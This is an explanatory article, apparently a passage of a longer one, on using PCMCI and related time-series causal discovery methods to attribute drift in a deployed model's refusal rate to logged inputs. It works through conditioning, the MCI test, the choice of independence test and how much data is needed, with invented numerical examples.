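# Attributing drift in a deployed model's behaviour to its inputs with time-series causal discovery: what PCMCI and related methods can and cannot identify

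## What is being asked when a model's drift is attributed to its inputs?

Drift attribution means explaining why a deployed machine-learning model's behaviour changed over time. Operators usually log some measure of that behaviour, such as the model's daily refusal rate or mean score. They also log many variables that might influence it, such as the make-up of incoming traffic, features computed along the way, and configuration settings. The measure of behaviour over time is an output series, and a recorded variable that may influence it is an upstream input. Drift is a change in the distribution of the output series between two periods.

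Time-series causal discovery offers one set of tools for this task. It tries to infer from records alone, without experiments, which series influence which others and after what delay. PCMCI is the most prominent method that does this by testing for statistical independence. *Detecting and quantifying causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, Nowack and colleagues, 2019) introduced PCMCI and tried it on climate records, heartbeats and simulated data. The method is now standard in Earth science. The AI use that *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes is choosing the inputs of a neural prediction model, which is a different task from explaining why a finished model's outputs changed.

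An invented case shows the difference. An assistant answers customers' questions using passages it fetches from a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents. It refuses 4.5 percent of prompts on an average day in March and 7.5 percent in April. Over the same period, the share of non-English prompts grows from 20 to 30 percent, and prompts get longer. The average age of the index rises from 10 to 20 days because the team rebuilds it less often. The team also switches to a new model version on 1 April. Someone then asks what drove the drift.

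### Four questions in one

Since the case is invented, its true workings can be anything. Let them be these, in percentage points:

```
March:  refusal rate = 2 + 0.10 × non-English share + 0.05 × index age + noise
April:  refusal rate = 2 + 0.15 × non-English share + 0.05 × index age + noise
```

The new version's rule differs from the old one only in being more sensitive to prompts that are not in English. The rule does not use prompt length, which rose only because the same sentence takes more tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) in some languages than in others.

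"What drove the drift?" can mean at least four things. One is the *link question* of which inputs directly cause the output. In this example, they are language mix, index age and model version, but not prompt length. Another is the *strength question* of how much the output would change if someone changed an input by a given amount. In March, ten more percentage points of non-English traffic would add one percentage point to the refusal rate, and ten more days of index age would add half a point.

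The *share question* is how much of the three-point rise each input accounts for. Index age accounts for half a point. The shift in language would have added one point under the old version, and the new version would have added one point with the old traffic. The remaining half point arose only because both changed, so any division of the drift among the inputs needs a convention for splitting that half point.

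The final question, the *mechanism question*, is which mechanism changed, where a mechanism is the rule, possibly noisy, that generates a variable from its direct causes. The answer depends partly on what the team logged. If the team recorded the model version, version is another input, and the rule that turns version, language mix and index age into refusals is the same in April as in March. The changes are then in the version setting and in whatever governs the customers' languages and the rebuild schedule. If nobody recorded the version, the rule for refusals itself changed. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second situation by including model version and data freshness in the causal graph, as variables that condition how a system turns inputs into outputs.

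The strength of an input's effect can easily differ from its share of the drift. A safety filter's threshold might have an enormous effect on refusals but a share of zero, because nobody changed it in either month. No statistical method would find the link from the logs either, since a series that never varies shows no association with anything. An input with a weak effect can have a large share if it changed a lot.

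Runge and colleagues describe PCMCI as a way to find whether links exist at different lags. They call the strength of those links "a follow-up question", but PCMCI can help answer it too. In simulations with 20 series and 150 time steps, they regressed each series on only the direct causes that PCMCI had found for it. This detected the effects nearly as often as a regression on the true direct causes did.

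*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) separates the usual causal question, what would happen to one variable if we intervened on another, from the question of which mechanisms are responsible for a change that has already happened. In one example, X₂ equals 2X₁ plus noise before the change and X₁³ plus noise afterwards. X₁ causes X₂ in both periods, so even a method that identified every causal link correctly would return the same graph for both, and an analyst who looked only at the graphs would miss the change in mechanism.

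Operators ask these questions in their own words. In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) treat it as routine for an online marketplace to ask why revenue dropped this month and whether traffic, pricing or selection was mainly responsible, which is the share question. They also warn that comparing one month with the next, on roughly 30 daily observations (the amount of data in the refusal example), often gives unstable answers when the method has to estimate every mechanism from the data. Leest and colleagues list what an engineer wants to know after an alert: which team's subsystem is responsible, which component inside it, and whether a natural change outside the system could explain the shift. These are versions of the mechanism question, and the answer determines whether someone reverts a pipeline change, retrains the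 model or does nothing.

### From the world to the inputs, and from the inputs to the output

The causes of a refusal rate lie along two stretches of road, and an operator's knowledge of them is very unequal:

```
events in the world → inputs          (usually unknown)
inputs → model → refusal rate         (built by the operator)
```

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish the true features of an object from the values entered into an algorithm. It may be unclear how the true features cause one another, and the thing being predicted may even cause the features. But the entered values cause the algorithm's output by construction, and no other causal knowledge is needed to work out what changing them would do. The paper is about explaining single predictions, but the distinction also applies to drift. An operator who wonders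 whether a new version of a model refuses more often can rerun earlier prompts through it.

One difficulty in carrying it over is that the assistant reads individual prompts and passages from the index, not daily summaries such as "30 percent non-English". The operator can rerun the assistant on the prompts and index, but a method like PCMCI is given only the daily series that summarise them.

The link from the world to the inputs is harder to trace. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave a shopping site. Page visits from younger users drop suddenly and trigger an alert. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers might have skewed the traffic temporarily, which is harmless. A competitor's sale might have changed younger users' behaviour, in which case the model needs retraining. Or an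 unannounced change in the data format might have corrupted the feed. The alert is the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to tell them apart using error logs, campaign calendars and market news, none of which are among the model's inputs. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) makes the same division by role, with domain experts asking whether an external event caused the drop in performance and engineers asking about a failed job, corrupted data or an infrastructure failure.

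The model's earlier outputs can also affect its inputs, and any account of where the inputs come from has to allow for this. Customers who are refused may rephrase at greater length or give up, so today's refusals can affect tomorrow's prompts.

### Reading a causal graph

In *Causal network reconstruction from time series*, Runge (2018) defines X as a cause of Y if and only if an intervention on X has an effect on Y. The intervention need not be feasible in practice. Butler and colleagues count three definitions, and depending on the method, an arrow from X to Y may mean that X helps to predict Y, that the two have synchronised dynamics, or that Y would respond if someone changed X. An operator looking for something to fix wants the last of these. In the invented case, prompt length could predict refusals well even if shortening the prompts had no effect on them.

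With time series, the graph has a node for each variable at each time step. Each arrow is a direct causal link with a lag, the number of steps between cause and effect. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Three small patterns explain most correct and incorrect readings of such a graph, and they are easiest to describe without lags.

```
common cause:   prompt length ← language mix → refusal rate
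chain:          rebuild schedule → index age → refusal rate
collider:       prompt length → response time ← model version
```

In the common-cause pattern, prompt length and refusals rise and fall together though neither affects the other. Conditioning on language mix removes the association. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only days on which it has the same value, or making the equivalent adjustment by regression. Among days with 25 percent non-English traffic, for example, those with longer prompts have no more refusals than the others. A conditional independence test is a statistical test of whether two variables are still related once the analyst holds certain others fixed.

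The chain behaves the same way under conditioning, but its causal meaning is different. The rebuild schedule does affect refusals, but only through index age. Once the analyst knows how old the index is, the schedule gives no further information about refusals. A graph of direct links will therefore have no arrow from schedule to refusals, even though changing the schedule can still change them.

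A collider is a common effect, and here conditioning does harm. Suppose long prompts slow the assistant down and so does the new version. Length and version need have nothing to do with each other. But look only at slow days: if the prompts were short, the new version was probably running. Holding response time fixed has created an association between its two causes. And since the version affects refusals, it has created one between prompt length and refusals too:

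```
prompt length → [response time] ← model version → refusal rate
```

So it is bad advice to control for every variable in the log. The right variables to hold fixed depend on the causal graph, which the analyst is trying to find.

Intervention differs from conditioning because it cuts the arrows into the variable that someone sets. If the operator pads every prompt with harmless filler, prompt length no longer depends on language:

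```
operator → prompt length        language mix → refusal rate
```

In symbols, P(refusals | length = x) is the distribution of refusals on days when prompts happened to have length x, and P(refusals | do(length = x)) is the distribution we would see if someone set their length to x. In the invented case, the first varies with x because of language mix, while the second stays the same.

### What has to be true for the data to reveal the graph

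Independence tests assess statistical dependence between variables, and inferring causal arrows from their results requires assumptions. PCMCI relies on several, four of which matter most here.

Causal sufficiency is the assumption that every common cause of the recorded variables is itself recorded. An unlogged news event that brings in new customers and also makes them ask about a sensitive subject would violate it.

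Under the causal Markov condition, the rest of the past carries no further information about a variable once we know its parents. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (2020) notes that this holds automatically when each variable is a function of its parents and an independent noise term.

Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph and not a coincidence. Runge gives an example in which it fails. X affects Y and Y affects Z, each with a coefficient of 0.6, and X also affects Z directly with a coefficient of −0.36. Since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the two routes cancel and X looks unrelated to Z. Such exact cancellation is arguably rare in nature, though near-cancellation is a real problem in small samples. That argument seems weaker for deployed software,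 because people tune it. For example, a team that keeps adjusting a filter to hold the refusal rate steady is creating this kind of cancellation.

Causal stationarity is the assumption that the causal graph and its mechanisms stay the same over time, even if the variables' levels move. Butler and colleagues illustrate it with a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus fresh noise. The variance grows without limit, but the rule that generates each value never changes. Runge's weaker version requires only that the same links persist, and lets their strength fluctuate. If nobody logged the switch of model version on 1 April, the stricter assumption fails, because the effect of language mix on refusals rose from 0.10 to 0.15. Runge's version still holds, because language mix affects refusals in both months.

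Runge and colleagues think causal sufficiency is probably the strongest of these assumptions, and Butler and colleagues call it entirely untestable, so experts have to judge whether it holds. If it fails, an unrecorded common cause can easily produce a false link but is much less likely to hide a real one. An absent link is therefore safer to interpret than a detected one, provided the test had enough data to detect a real link.

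### Why correlation over time is not enough

The input that best tracks the refusal rate may not be causing it to change, because one series can correlate with later values of another without affecting it. For example, sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific affect air temperatures over British Columbia, and physics rules out the reverse on these time scales. Yet Runge and colleagues found that in 468 months of data the two correlate whichever series is delayed. After they conditioned on the past of both series, the association from the Pacific to British Columbia shrank from about 0.3 to 0.1 but remained significant, and the reverse association was no longer significant.

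Trends make correlations more misleading. The retrieval index's age rises steadily between rebuilds, so it will correlate with anything else that happens to rise over the same weeks. In one of Runge's examples, three series share a wandering common signal. When the analysis leaves that signal out, even a causal method returns a graph with almost every possible link. Simple correlation cannot adjust for such a signal at all. Even a perfect correlation does not show that a model uses an input. Janzing and colleagues consider a function that returns its first input and ignores its second. If the two inputs are always equal in the data, the ignored one matches the output exactly.

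Even when we know the causes, correlation can give a misleading ranking of their strength. In simulations with 20 series, Runge and colleagues gave every link between series the same true strength, then estimated each by regressing the effect on that one cause. The estimates ranged from zero to high values. These differences reflected how strongly each series depended on its own past and what else was driving it.

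Correlation is the wrong measure for the share question. Suppose that in another deployment, non-English traffic and refusals both jump every weekend, so their daily correlation over two months is very high. If the average language mix was the same in both months, and the weekends looked alike, language mix still accounts for none of the difference in refusals between the months.

Even a change in correlation does not establish that a mechanism in the model has changed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical counterexample. Sicker patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes, the observed association between treatment and recovery can change too, even though the treatment works on each kind of patient as it did before. Similarly, an influx of a new kind of customer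 could change the correlation between prompt length and refusals even though the assistant treats each prompt as it did before.

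## How does PCMCI decide that one series drives another?

PCMCI refines an older idea from economics. In 1969 Clive Granger proposed that a series X causes a series Y if the past of X helps to predict Y, over and above everything else the forecaster knows. If Z stands for all the other recorded series, the condition is:

```
Var( Y(t+1) | past of X, Y and Z )  <  Var( Y(t+1) | past of Y and Z )
```

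Each side is the variance left in the next value of Y given the listed pasts, so a smaller value means a better forecast. In its simplest form, which Butler and colleagues set out, the test compares two regressions. One predicts Y from its own past, and the other adds the past of X. If the added terms improve the fit by more than chance would, X "Granger-causes" Y.

This is causation in the predictive sense, but an operator needs to know how the system would respond to an intervention. Systems that respond differently to interventions can generate identical observational data, so any method of this kind also needs assumptions such as causal sufficiency and faithfulness.

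Accounting for "everything else" is also difficult in practice. Granger originally wanted the forecaster to have "all the information in the universe", as *Granger Causality Testing in High-Dimensional VARs* (2019) recounts, because X can appear to cause Y when the analyst has left out a cause of both. Including every series that might matter would guard against this, but each one adds more coefficients to estimate, and standard tests break down when there are too many.

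A few series are enough to reach that point. In the refusal example, the team might log language mix, prompt length, index age, the rebuild schedule, model version, response time and the refusal rate. With lags of up to a week, a regression for the refusal rate has 7 × 7 = 49 coefficients. March and April have 61 days, but only 54 of them have a full week of data before them.

*Causal information approach to partial conditioning in multivariate data sets* (2011) describes the same problem. Tests on pairs of series also pick up indirect links, while tests that condition on all the other variables need a great deal of data. The paper proposes conditioning on a small, fixed number of variables. PCMCI also conditions on only a few, but the number depends on the data.

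### What irrelevant series cost

Runge and colleagues used temperature records from the Pacific and British Columbia to measure how much conditioning on too many variables weakens a link. They measured the link by partial correlation, which is the correlation left between two variables after regression has removed what other variables explain. After conditioning on the past of both series, the partial correlation that remained for the Pacific link was 0.1 at a lag of two months. Its p-value was 0.037, narrowly significant at the 5 percent level.

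They then invented a third series, Z, equal to twice the previous month's Pacific temperature plus random noise. Z has no effect on British Columbia, but an analyst would not know that and might reasonably include it. They generated Z 500 times with fresh noise and conditioned on the past of all three series each time. The Pacific link was now significant in only 53 percent of the runs.

The partial correlation had fallen only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09, because last month's Z is a noisy copy of the Pacific temperature two months ago, so holding Z fixed partly holds the cause fixed too. When Runge and colleagues made Z independent of the Pacific, the partial correlation returned to 0.10 and the detection rate was 85 percent. Most of the loss in detection therefore came from conditioning on an effect of the cause, and less from having more coefficients to estimate.

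Estimating many extra coefficients does make the link harder to detect, though. When the researchers added six more series, unrelated to either temperature, the partial correlation stayed at 0.09 but the detection rate fell to 40 percent. With all seven extra series present, PCMCI gave a partial correlation of about 0.10 and found the link in more than 80 percent of runs.

These percentages reflect only changes in the invented series, because the two temperature records were the same in every run. If someone could rerun the climate, a true partial correlation of 0.1 over about 450 months would reach significance only a little more than half the time, whatever the method. The original p-value was so close to 0.05 that a tiny loss was enough to make the link non-significant. The experiment is good evidence about where the loss comes from, but the loss would have affected a stronger link much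 less.

### Selecting likely parents

PCMCI avoids most of this problem by first working out which variables to hold fixed. Under the causal Markov condition, holding a variable's parents fixed is enough. Nobody knows the parents in advance, so the first stage estimates them for each series, using a fast version of the PC algorithm.

A small invented system shows the steps. Let A and B be upstream inputs and Y the output series, with A(t−1) meaning the value of A one step earlier:

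```
A(t) = 0.8 A(t−1) + noise
B(t) = 0.7 A(t−1) + noise
Y(t) = 0.5 B(t−1) + noise
```

All the noises are independent and have variance 1. A affects Y, but only through B. Suppose the analyst allows lags of up to two steps. Then Y(t) has six candidate parents, and every one of them correlates with it:

| Candidate | Correlation with Y(t) | Partial correlation given B(t−1) |
|---|---|---|
| B(t−1) | 0.61 | – |
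| A(t−2) | 0.46 | 0 |
| A(t−1) | 0.37 | 0 |
| B(t−2) | 0.28 | 0 |
| Y(t−1) | 0.17 | 0 |
| Y(t−2) | 0.14 | 0 |

The algorithm first tests each candidate without conditioning on anything and drops those that show no significant dependence. With plenty of data, all six remain here. The algorithm then ranks the remaining candidates by the strength of their dependence.

In the next round, PCMCI tests each candidate again while holding the strongest of the others fixed. For five of the six candidates, that is B(t−1). Since Y(t) is half of B(t−1) plus fresh noise, fixing B(t−1) leaves only the noise, which past values cannot predict. The correlation between A(t−2) and Y(t) therefore falls from 0.46 to zero, and the other four correlations also fall to zero. PCMCI tests B(t−1) while holding A(t−2), the next strongest candidate, fixed. The partial correlation is 0.45, so B(t−1) remains a candidate.

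Further rounds would hold the two strongest other candidates fixed, then the three strongest, and so on until too few candidates remained. The algorithm can stop here because only B(t−1) is left.

In each round, the standard PC algorithm tries many combinations of conditions and drops a candidate if any one of them makes it look independent. PCMCI tries only the strongest combination, which is faster and less likely to eliminate a true parent by chance.

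With real data, the selection is deliberately lenient. At a typical threshold of 0.2, a candidate with no connection to Y has about a one in five chance of passing a test, so one of the five false candidates in this example would probably remain. This does little harm, since it only adds one more variable for the next stage to hold fixed. Losing a true parent is worse, because the next stage may then fail to rule out a false link.

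### The MCI test

The second stage goes back to every pair of series at every lag, including those that the first stage dropped. To decide whether X drives Y at lag τ, it tests this independence:

```
X(t−τ) ⫫ Y(t)  |  P(Y(t)) without X(t−τ),  P(X(t−τ))
```

The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of", the bar means "given", and P stands for the parents selected in the first stage. The test holds fixed the other parents of the effect and the parents of the cause. If the test rejects independence, PCMCI draws an arrow.

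To test A(t−2) against Y(t), PCMCI conditions on B(t−1) (the parent of Y(t)) and A(t−3) (the parent of A(t−2)). The partial correlation is zero, so PCMCI draws no arrow. To test B(t−1) against Y(t), it conditions only on A(t−2), the parent of B(t−1). Removing what A(t−2) explains leaves B's own noise in B(t−1), and half of that noise plus Y's own noise in Y(t). The correlation between these remainders is 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45.

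Retesting the dropped pairs can recover a real link. In the earlier example, X affects Z both directly and through Y, and the two effects cancel. The first stage drops X from Z's candidate parents because X and Z look unrelated, but the second stage tests them again while holding Y fixed. If X doesn't depend on its own past and all the noise terms have variance 1, the direct effect then appears as a partial correlation of about −0.3.

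In the preprint of the PCMCI paper, Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, derive a general formula for the MCI value of a linear link with coefficient c:

```
MCI value = c σX / √( σY² + c² σX² )
```

Here σX and σY are the standard deviations of the noise in X and in Y. The formula does not include the coefficients 0.8 and 0.7 from the example. If A carried over 0.95 of its previous value instead of 0.8, the plain correlation between B(t−1) and Y(t) would rise from 0.61 to 0.78, while the MCI value would stay at 0.45.

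The climate experiment showed the same property. The six unrelated series included three pairs with identical coefficients but different amounts of carry-over from month to month. Full conditioning gave the pairs partial correlations of 0.15, 0.13 and 0.11, and PCMCI gave about 0.14 for each.

Runge and colleagues therefore suggest using MCI values to rank links by strength. Such a ranking needs care, because an MCI value depends on the noise as well as the coefficient. If B's noise had twice the standard deviation, the MCI value would rise from 0.45 to 0.71, even though a one-unit change in B would still move Y by half a unit. The regression coefficient is therefore a better measure of a link's strength.

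The preprint also contains a proof that, with unlimited data, the MCI test never sees a weaker dependence than full conditioning does. Write I for conditional mutual information, a general measure of how much two variables reveal about each other once others are known. Let "parents" be the conditions of the MCI test and "rest" the remaining past. Then:

```
I(X; Y | parents)  =  I(X; Y | parents, rest)  +  I(rest; Y | parents)
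   MCI test             full conditioning           zero or more
```

The last term is positive when the rest of the past contains information about X, as the artificial series Z did about the Pacific temperature. Full conditioning discards that part of the evidence.

### Why the cause's own parents matter

Conditioning on the parents of the effect would in theory be enough to separate a true link from an indirect one. PCMCI also conditions on the parents of the cause because of autocorrelation, the tendency of a series to resemble its own recent past.

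Two unrelated series, each equal to 0.9 times its previous value plus noise, can easily appear correlated over 150 days. Both change slowly, so if they happen to spend the same few weeks above average, the correlation will look strong. A standard test treats the 150 days as independent observations, but for judging this correlation they are worth only about 16. As a result, a test designed to give a false positive 5 percent of the time will give one about half the time.

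Conditioning on yesterday's Y removes the carry-over from Y, but X is still wandering. The MCI test removes it from both:

```
ρ( X(t−τ), Y(t) | X(t−τ−1), Y(t−1) )  =  ρ( noise of X at t−τ, noise of Y at t )  =  0
```

After conditioning, only the part of each series that was new at that moment remains, which is why the test has "momentary" in its name. New noise on one day is independent of new noise on the next, so the standard test's assumption of independent samples holds and its false-alarm rate is about right.

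Runge and colleagues also tried remedies that need less computation. Dropping the cause's parents from the conditions produced too many false links in their simulations, and removing each series' day-to-day carry-over beforehand did not fix the problem. It did work to keep only the strongest parent of the cause, or the strongest three, probably because the strongest parent is usually the cause's own previous value.

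The mathematical result assumes that noise is additive and that the cause's noise does not reach the effect's other parents. The second assumption fails for A(t−2) and Y(t) because A's noise feeds into B(t−1). The test still works in this small system because the residuals happen to be independent from one step to the next, but the general result does not guarantee that it will.

Conditioning on the cause's parents also limits the test to the part of an input that those parents do not predict. Suppose nobody rebuilds the retrieval index for a month, so its age rises by exactly one day per day. Yesterday's age then determines today's, σX in the formula is zero, and the test cannot detect the index's effect, even if its ageing is causing more refusals. Runge and colleagues warn that PCMCI is poorly suited to highly deterministic systems for this reason, and many configuration settings and scheduled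 jobs are highly deterministic.

### Choosing the settings

The analyst has to choose a maximum lag, a threshold for the selection stage and a final significance level.

The maximum lag should cover the slowest effect in the system. If it is too short, the analysis can miss a delayed common cause that explains why two series move together. Runge and colleagues recommend erring on the long side, for example by using the largest lag at which the series still correlate significantly. In their view, a longer maximum mostly adds computing time.

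Butler and colleagues are more cautious about long windows in general, because irrelevant lags add noise to the conditions and can increase false discoveries. This affects PCMCI less than full conditioning, because PCMCI's first stage discards most irrelevant lags. But its second stage still tests every lag, so a longer window creates more chances for a false link.

Runge and colleagues treat the selection threshold as a tuning parameter, not a significance level. The first stage runs many tests in sequence, each depending on the results of the last, so the threshold does not correspond to any overall error rate. If it is too strict, the first stage drops true parents, and false links appear in the second stage. A threshold that is too lenient makes real links harder to detect because the first stage keeps too many conditions. At a threshold of 1, the first stage drops nothing and PCMCI becomes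 full conditioning.

For the linear test, they ran the selection at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and picked a value for each series by the Akaike information criterion:

```
n log(RSS) + 2k
```

Here n is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of squared errors when the selected parents predict the series, and k is the number of parents. The lowest total is best, so an extra parent must improve the prediction enough to justify including it. For the slower nonlinear tests they used a fixed 0.2.

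The final significance level applies to the MCI tests. *Constraint- and Score-Based Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery with Kernels* (2026) notes that PCMCI runs one of these tests for every ordered pair of series at every lag, including each series paired with itself. Seven series with seven lags make 343 tests, 49 of them for arrows into the refusal rate. If no real links existed, a 5 percent level would still produce about 17 arrows, two or three of them into the refusal rate.

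A common remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false arrows among those drawn. The Benjamini–Hochberg method multiplies each p-value by the total number of tests and divides it by the p-value's rank from the smallest. If the tenth-smallest of the 343 p-values is 0.001, its adjusted value is 0.001 × 343/10, or about 0.034, which passes at the 5 percent level. A p-value of 0.03 at the same rank would fail by a wide margin. Runge and colleagues left this correction out of their simulations because they wanted error rates for individual links, but an operator who plans to act on the arrows should normally use it.

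### Three independence tests

Both stages need a conditional independence test, and PCMCI can use any such test. Runge and colleagues used three, which differ in the kinds of dependence they can detect and in how much data and computation they need.

| Test | How it works | What it can detect | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParCorr | Linear regression on the conditions, then a correlation of the residuals | Linear links with Gaussian noise | Very fast |
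| GPDC | Flexible curve fitting on the conditions, then a general dependence test on the residuals | Linear and nonlinear links, if the noise is additive | Time grows with the cube of the series length; weaker than ParCorr on linear links in small samples |
| CMI | Direct estimate of conditional mutual information from each point's nearest neighbours | Almost any dependence | The test shuffles the data hundreds of times; weakest in small samples |

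The numbers given so far come from ParCorr, a test of linear partial correlation. ParCorr can miss a curved relationship, and it can also report a false link when a third variable has a curved effect on both series. For example, let X be Z² plus noise and Y be −Z² plus independent noise. X and Y are independent given Z, but ParCorr removes the effect of Z by fitting a straight line, which cannot capture Z². The curve remains in both residuals, so ParCorr reports a link between X and Y.

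GPDC handles this case. It fits the curve by Gaussian process regression, which does not require the analyst to specify the curve's shape. It then applies distance correlation, which is zero only if two variables are independent.

GPDC fails when the conditioning variables affect how much a variable fluctuates instead of its average level. Suppose X is Z times a zero-mean noise term and Y is −Z times another, independent one. The averages of X and Y don't depend on Z, so regressing them on Z removes nothing. But both fluctuate more when Z is large, and a general dependence test will detect that their large values coincide. Traffic volume could have this effect on daily averages, since two unrelated averages will both be noisier on days with few prompts.

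CMI can handle such cases because it doesn't use regression. To judge significance, the test compares the estimate with those from 500 shuffled copies of the data. The shuffling swaps values only between time steps when the conditions were similar. This generality requires a lot of data. In the 2019 simulations, strongly nonlinear links remained hard to find even with 500 time steps, or more than 16 months of daily logs.

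An operator's logs may not suit any of the three tests. All three assume continuous variables, for example, but model version is a category. *Tigramite*, the software package that implements PCMCI, also includes tests for categorical data, for mixtures of categories and numbers, and for linear links whose noise level varies over time.

The choice of test often depends on computing time. *CausalCompass* (2026), a benchmark of time-series methods, uses the linear test by default because of the scale of its experiments. *AutoCause* (2026) chooses the test automatically for PCMCI+, a later version of the algorithm. If its diagnostics suggest dependence that a linear measure represents poorly, it uses a nearest-neighbour CMI test. Otherwise it checks whether the residuals look Gaussian and picks either ParCorr or a rank-based variant. It can also rerun the analysis with all three tests and list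 the links that change. Rerunning seems sensible for anyone, since a link that appears under only one test may result from that test's assumptions.

### What the proofs cover

Runge and colleagues prove that PCMCI is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data it recovers the true graph. The proof assumes causal sufficiency, the causal Markov condition, faithfulness and stationarity. It also assumes that the conditional independence test is consistent for the kind of dependence in the data, and that there are no same-step links. The refusal example violates this last assumption, because language mix affects refusals on the same day. PCMCI+ allows for same-step links, and LPCMCI allows for both same-step links and unrecorded common causes.

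With unlimited data, the tests make no mistakes. Faithfulness means that a true parent stays associated with its effect whatever else the algorithm conditions on, so selection never drops it. The Markov condition means that any other candidate becomes independent of the effect once all the parents are among the conditions, so selection eventually removes it. The first stage therefore ends with exactly the right parents, and the MCI tests given those parents return exactly the right arrows.

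None of this bounds the error with 61 days of data, or with 6,100. Robins and colleagues showed in 2003 that no method based on independence tests can give such a bound without stronger assumptions, because a real dependence can always be too weak to detect in the available sample. In the A, B, Y system, if the coefficient from B to Y were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the MCI value would also be about 0.05. Detecting an effect that small four times out of five at the 5 percent level would take roughly 3,100 observations, or more than eight years of daily logs.

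A smaller problem is that PCMCI selects the conditions and runs the final tests on the same data, and the p-values do not account for this. Runge and colleagues saw no excess of false links from this in their simulations, but they note that splitting the data would be safer, though it would reduce detection power. They also have no finite-sample result for choosing the selection threshold.

Guarantees for limited data are possible in narrower settings. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a cautious variant of the PC algorithm and proves that it controls the false discovery rate in finite samples, for linear systems with Gaussian noise and under a very weak form of faithfulness. The proof is specific to that variant, so the guarantee does not extend to PCMCI.

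### Why a missing arrow is safer than a found one

Under faithfulness, a direct cause remains associated with its effect whatever other variables the analyst holds fixed. If holding some set of variables fixed makes two series independent, the analyst can therefore rule out a direct link between them, even if the log is incomplete. But to accept an arrow as causal, the analyst has to believe that no set of variables would have removed the association, including sets that contain unrecorded variables.

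The A, B, Y system illustrates this if the team forgets to log A. B has no effect on its own future, but A drives B at every step and carries over from one step to the next, so successive values of B have a correlation of 0.46. Without A, no logged variable can explain that correlation away, and PCMCI will draw a false arrow from B(t−1) to B(t). It will still correctly draw no arrow from Y to B, because B(t−2) is in the log and accounts for all of the association between Y(t−1) and B(t).

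If the team logs A but not B, PCMCI will draw an arrow from A(t−2) to Y(t). This arrow is causal, because changing A would change Y two steps later. It is "direct" only in the sense that no recorded variable lies between A and Y.

Short logs still limit what the operator can conclude from a missing arrow. With the 54 usable days of March and April, ParCorr would reliably detect only partial correlations of roughly 0.4 or more. If PCMCI finds no arrow from index age to refusals in those logs, the operator can rule out a strong linear link, but a modest one could easily exist.

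## What happens when the inputs depend on one another?

Upstream inputs usually depend on one another, as language mix and prompt length do in the refusal example. PCMCI can still find the right links despite this dependence. Runge and colleagues simulated networks of ten series that influenced one another over 150 time steps, and PCMCI's detection rate was above 70 percent for 99 percent of the true links. Lasso regression, which handles many inputs by setting weak coefficients to zero, consistently missed a significant share of them.

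Separating the effects of inputs depends on how much each input varies independently of the others. Correlation between two inputs increases the amount of data needed, and if they are nearly identical, it can take more than anyone could collect. If one input exactly determines the other, their effects can't be separated with any amount of data.

### Correlated inputs

Suppose two inputs, X and Z, affect the output series Y. We ignore timing for now, including effects between inputs within the same day.

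```
Y = βX + γZ + noise
```

Let X and Z each have mean zero and variance 1, with a correlation of ρ between them, and let the noise have standard deviation σ. To test whether X affects Y, ParCorr holds Z fixed by regressing both X and Y on it. Z accounts for a fraction ρ² of the variance in X. The remainder of Y is then β times the remainder of X, plus the noise:

```
variance left in X     =  1 − ρ²
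variance left in Y     =  β²(1 − ρ²) + σ²
covariance of the two  =  β(1 − ρ²)

partial correlation    =  β√(1 − ρ²) / √( β²(1 − ρ²) + σ² )
```

The partial correlation does not depend on γ, the strength of Z's own effect. If β is not zero, the partial correlation is zero only when ρ is 1 or −1, so with unlimited data the test finds the link unless the inputs are perfectly correlated.

With limited data, the correlation can be very expensive. Let β be 0.2 and σ be 1, so that a typical change in X moves the output by a fifth of a typical day's noise. To detect the link four times out of five at the 5 percent level, the analyst needs roughly this much data:

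| Correlation between inputs | Partial correlation of X and Y | Independent observations | At one per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.196 | 200 | under 7 months |
| 0.5 | 0.171 | 270 | 9 months |
| 0.9 | 0.087 | 1,040 | nearly 3 years |
| 0.99 | 0.028 | 9,900 | 27 years |
| 0.999 | 0.009 | 98,000 | about 270 years |

The last column assumes that each day is an independent observation, which is often false. *Causal-Audit* (Ruiz, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking data before causal discovery, notes that a year of daily temperatures may contain only a few dozen effectively independent samples. The MCI test avoids most of this loss of effective sample size, but it can use only the part of each input that was new that day. If X and Z each carry over 0.6 of their previous value and affect Y a day later, the test needs about 310 days when X and Z are uncorrelated and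 1,150 when ρ is 0.9.

Switching to hourly logs would yield 1,040 data points in about six weeks. However, an hourly refusal rate averages far fewer prompts, so it is noisier, and an input that changes once a day gains no extra variation.

Few deployed models keep the same mechanism for three years, so at a correlation of 0.9 ordinary logs will often be too short for an effect of this size. If the operator can vary one input independently of the other, for example by rebuilding the index at random times, the requirement falls back to about 200 observations.

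Correlated inputs can also produce false arrows. Suppose X is language mix, Z is prompt length, and length has no effect on refusals (γ = 0). With 200 independent observations and ρ = 0.9, prompt length will by chance correlate more strongly with refusals than language mix does in about a quarter of samples.

PCMCI's first stage tests language mix while holding prompt length fixed. With a threshold of 0.2, and ignoring all other inputs, this stage drops language mix about half the time. When that happens, the MCI test on prompt length no longer holds language mix fixed, and PCMCI draws a false arrow from prompt length in about 70 percent of those cases. More data fixes this, but an operator with only seven months of logs could easily shorten prompts whose length was doing no harm.

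### Nearly identical inputs

The variance inflation factor is a common measure of how far an input overlaps with the others:

```
VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)
```
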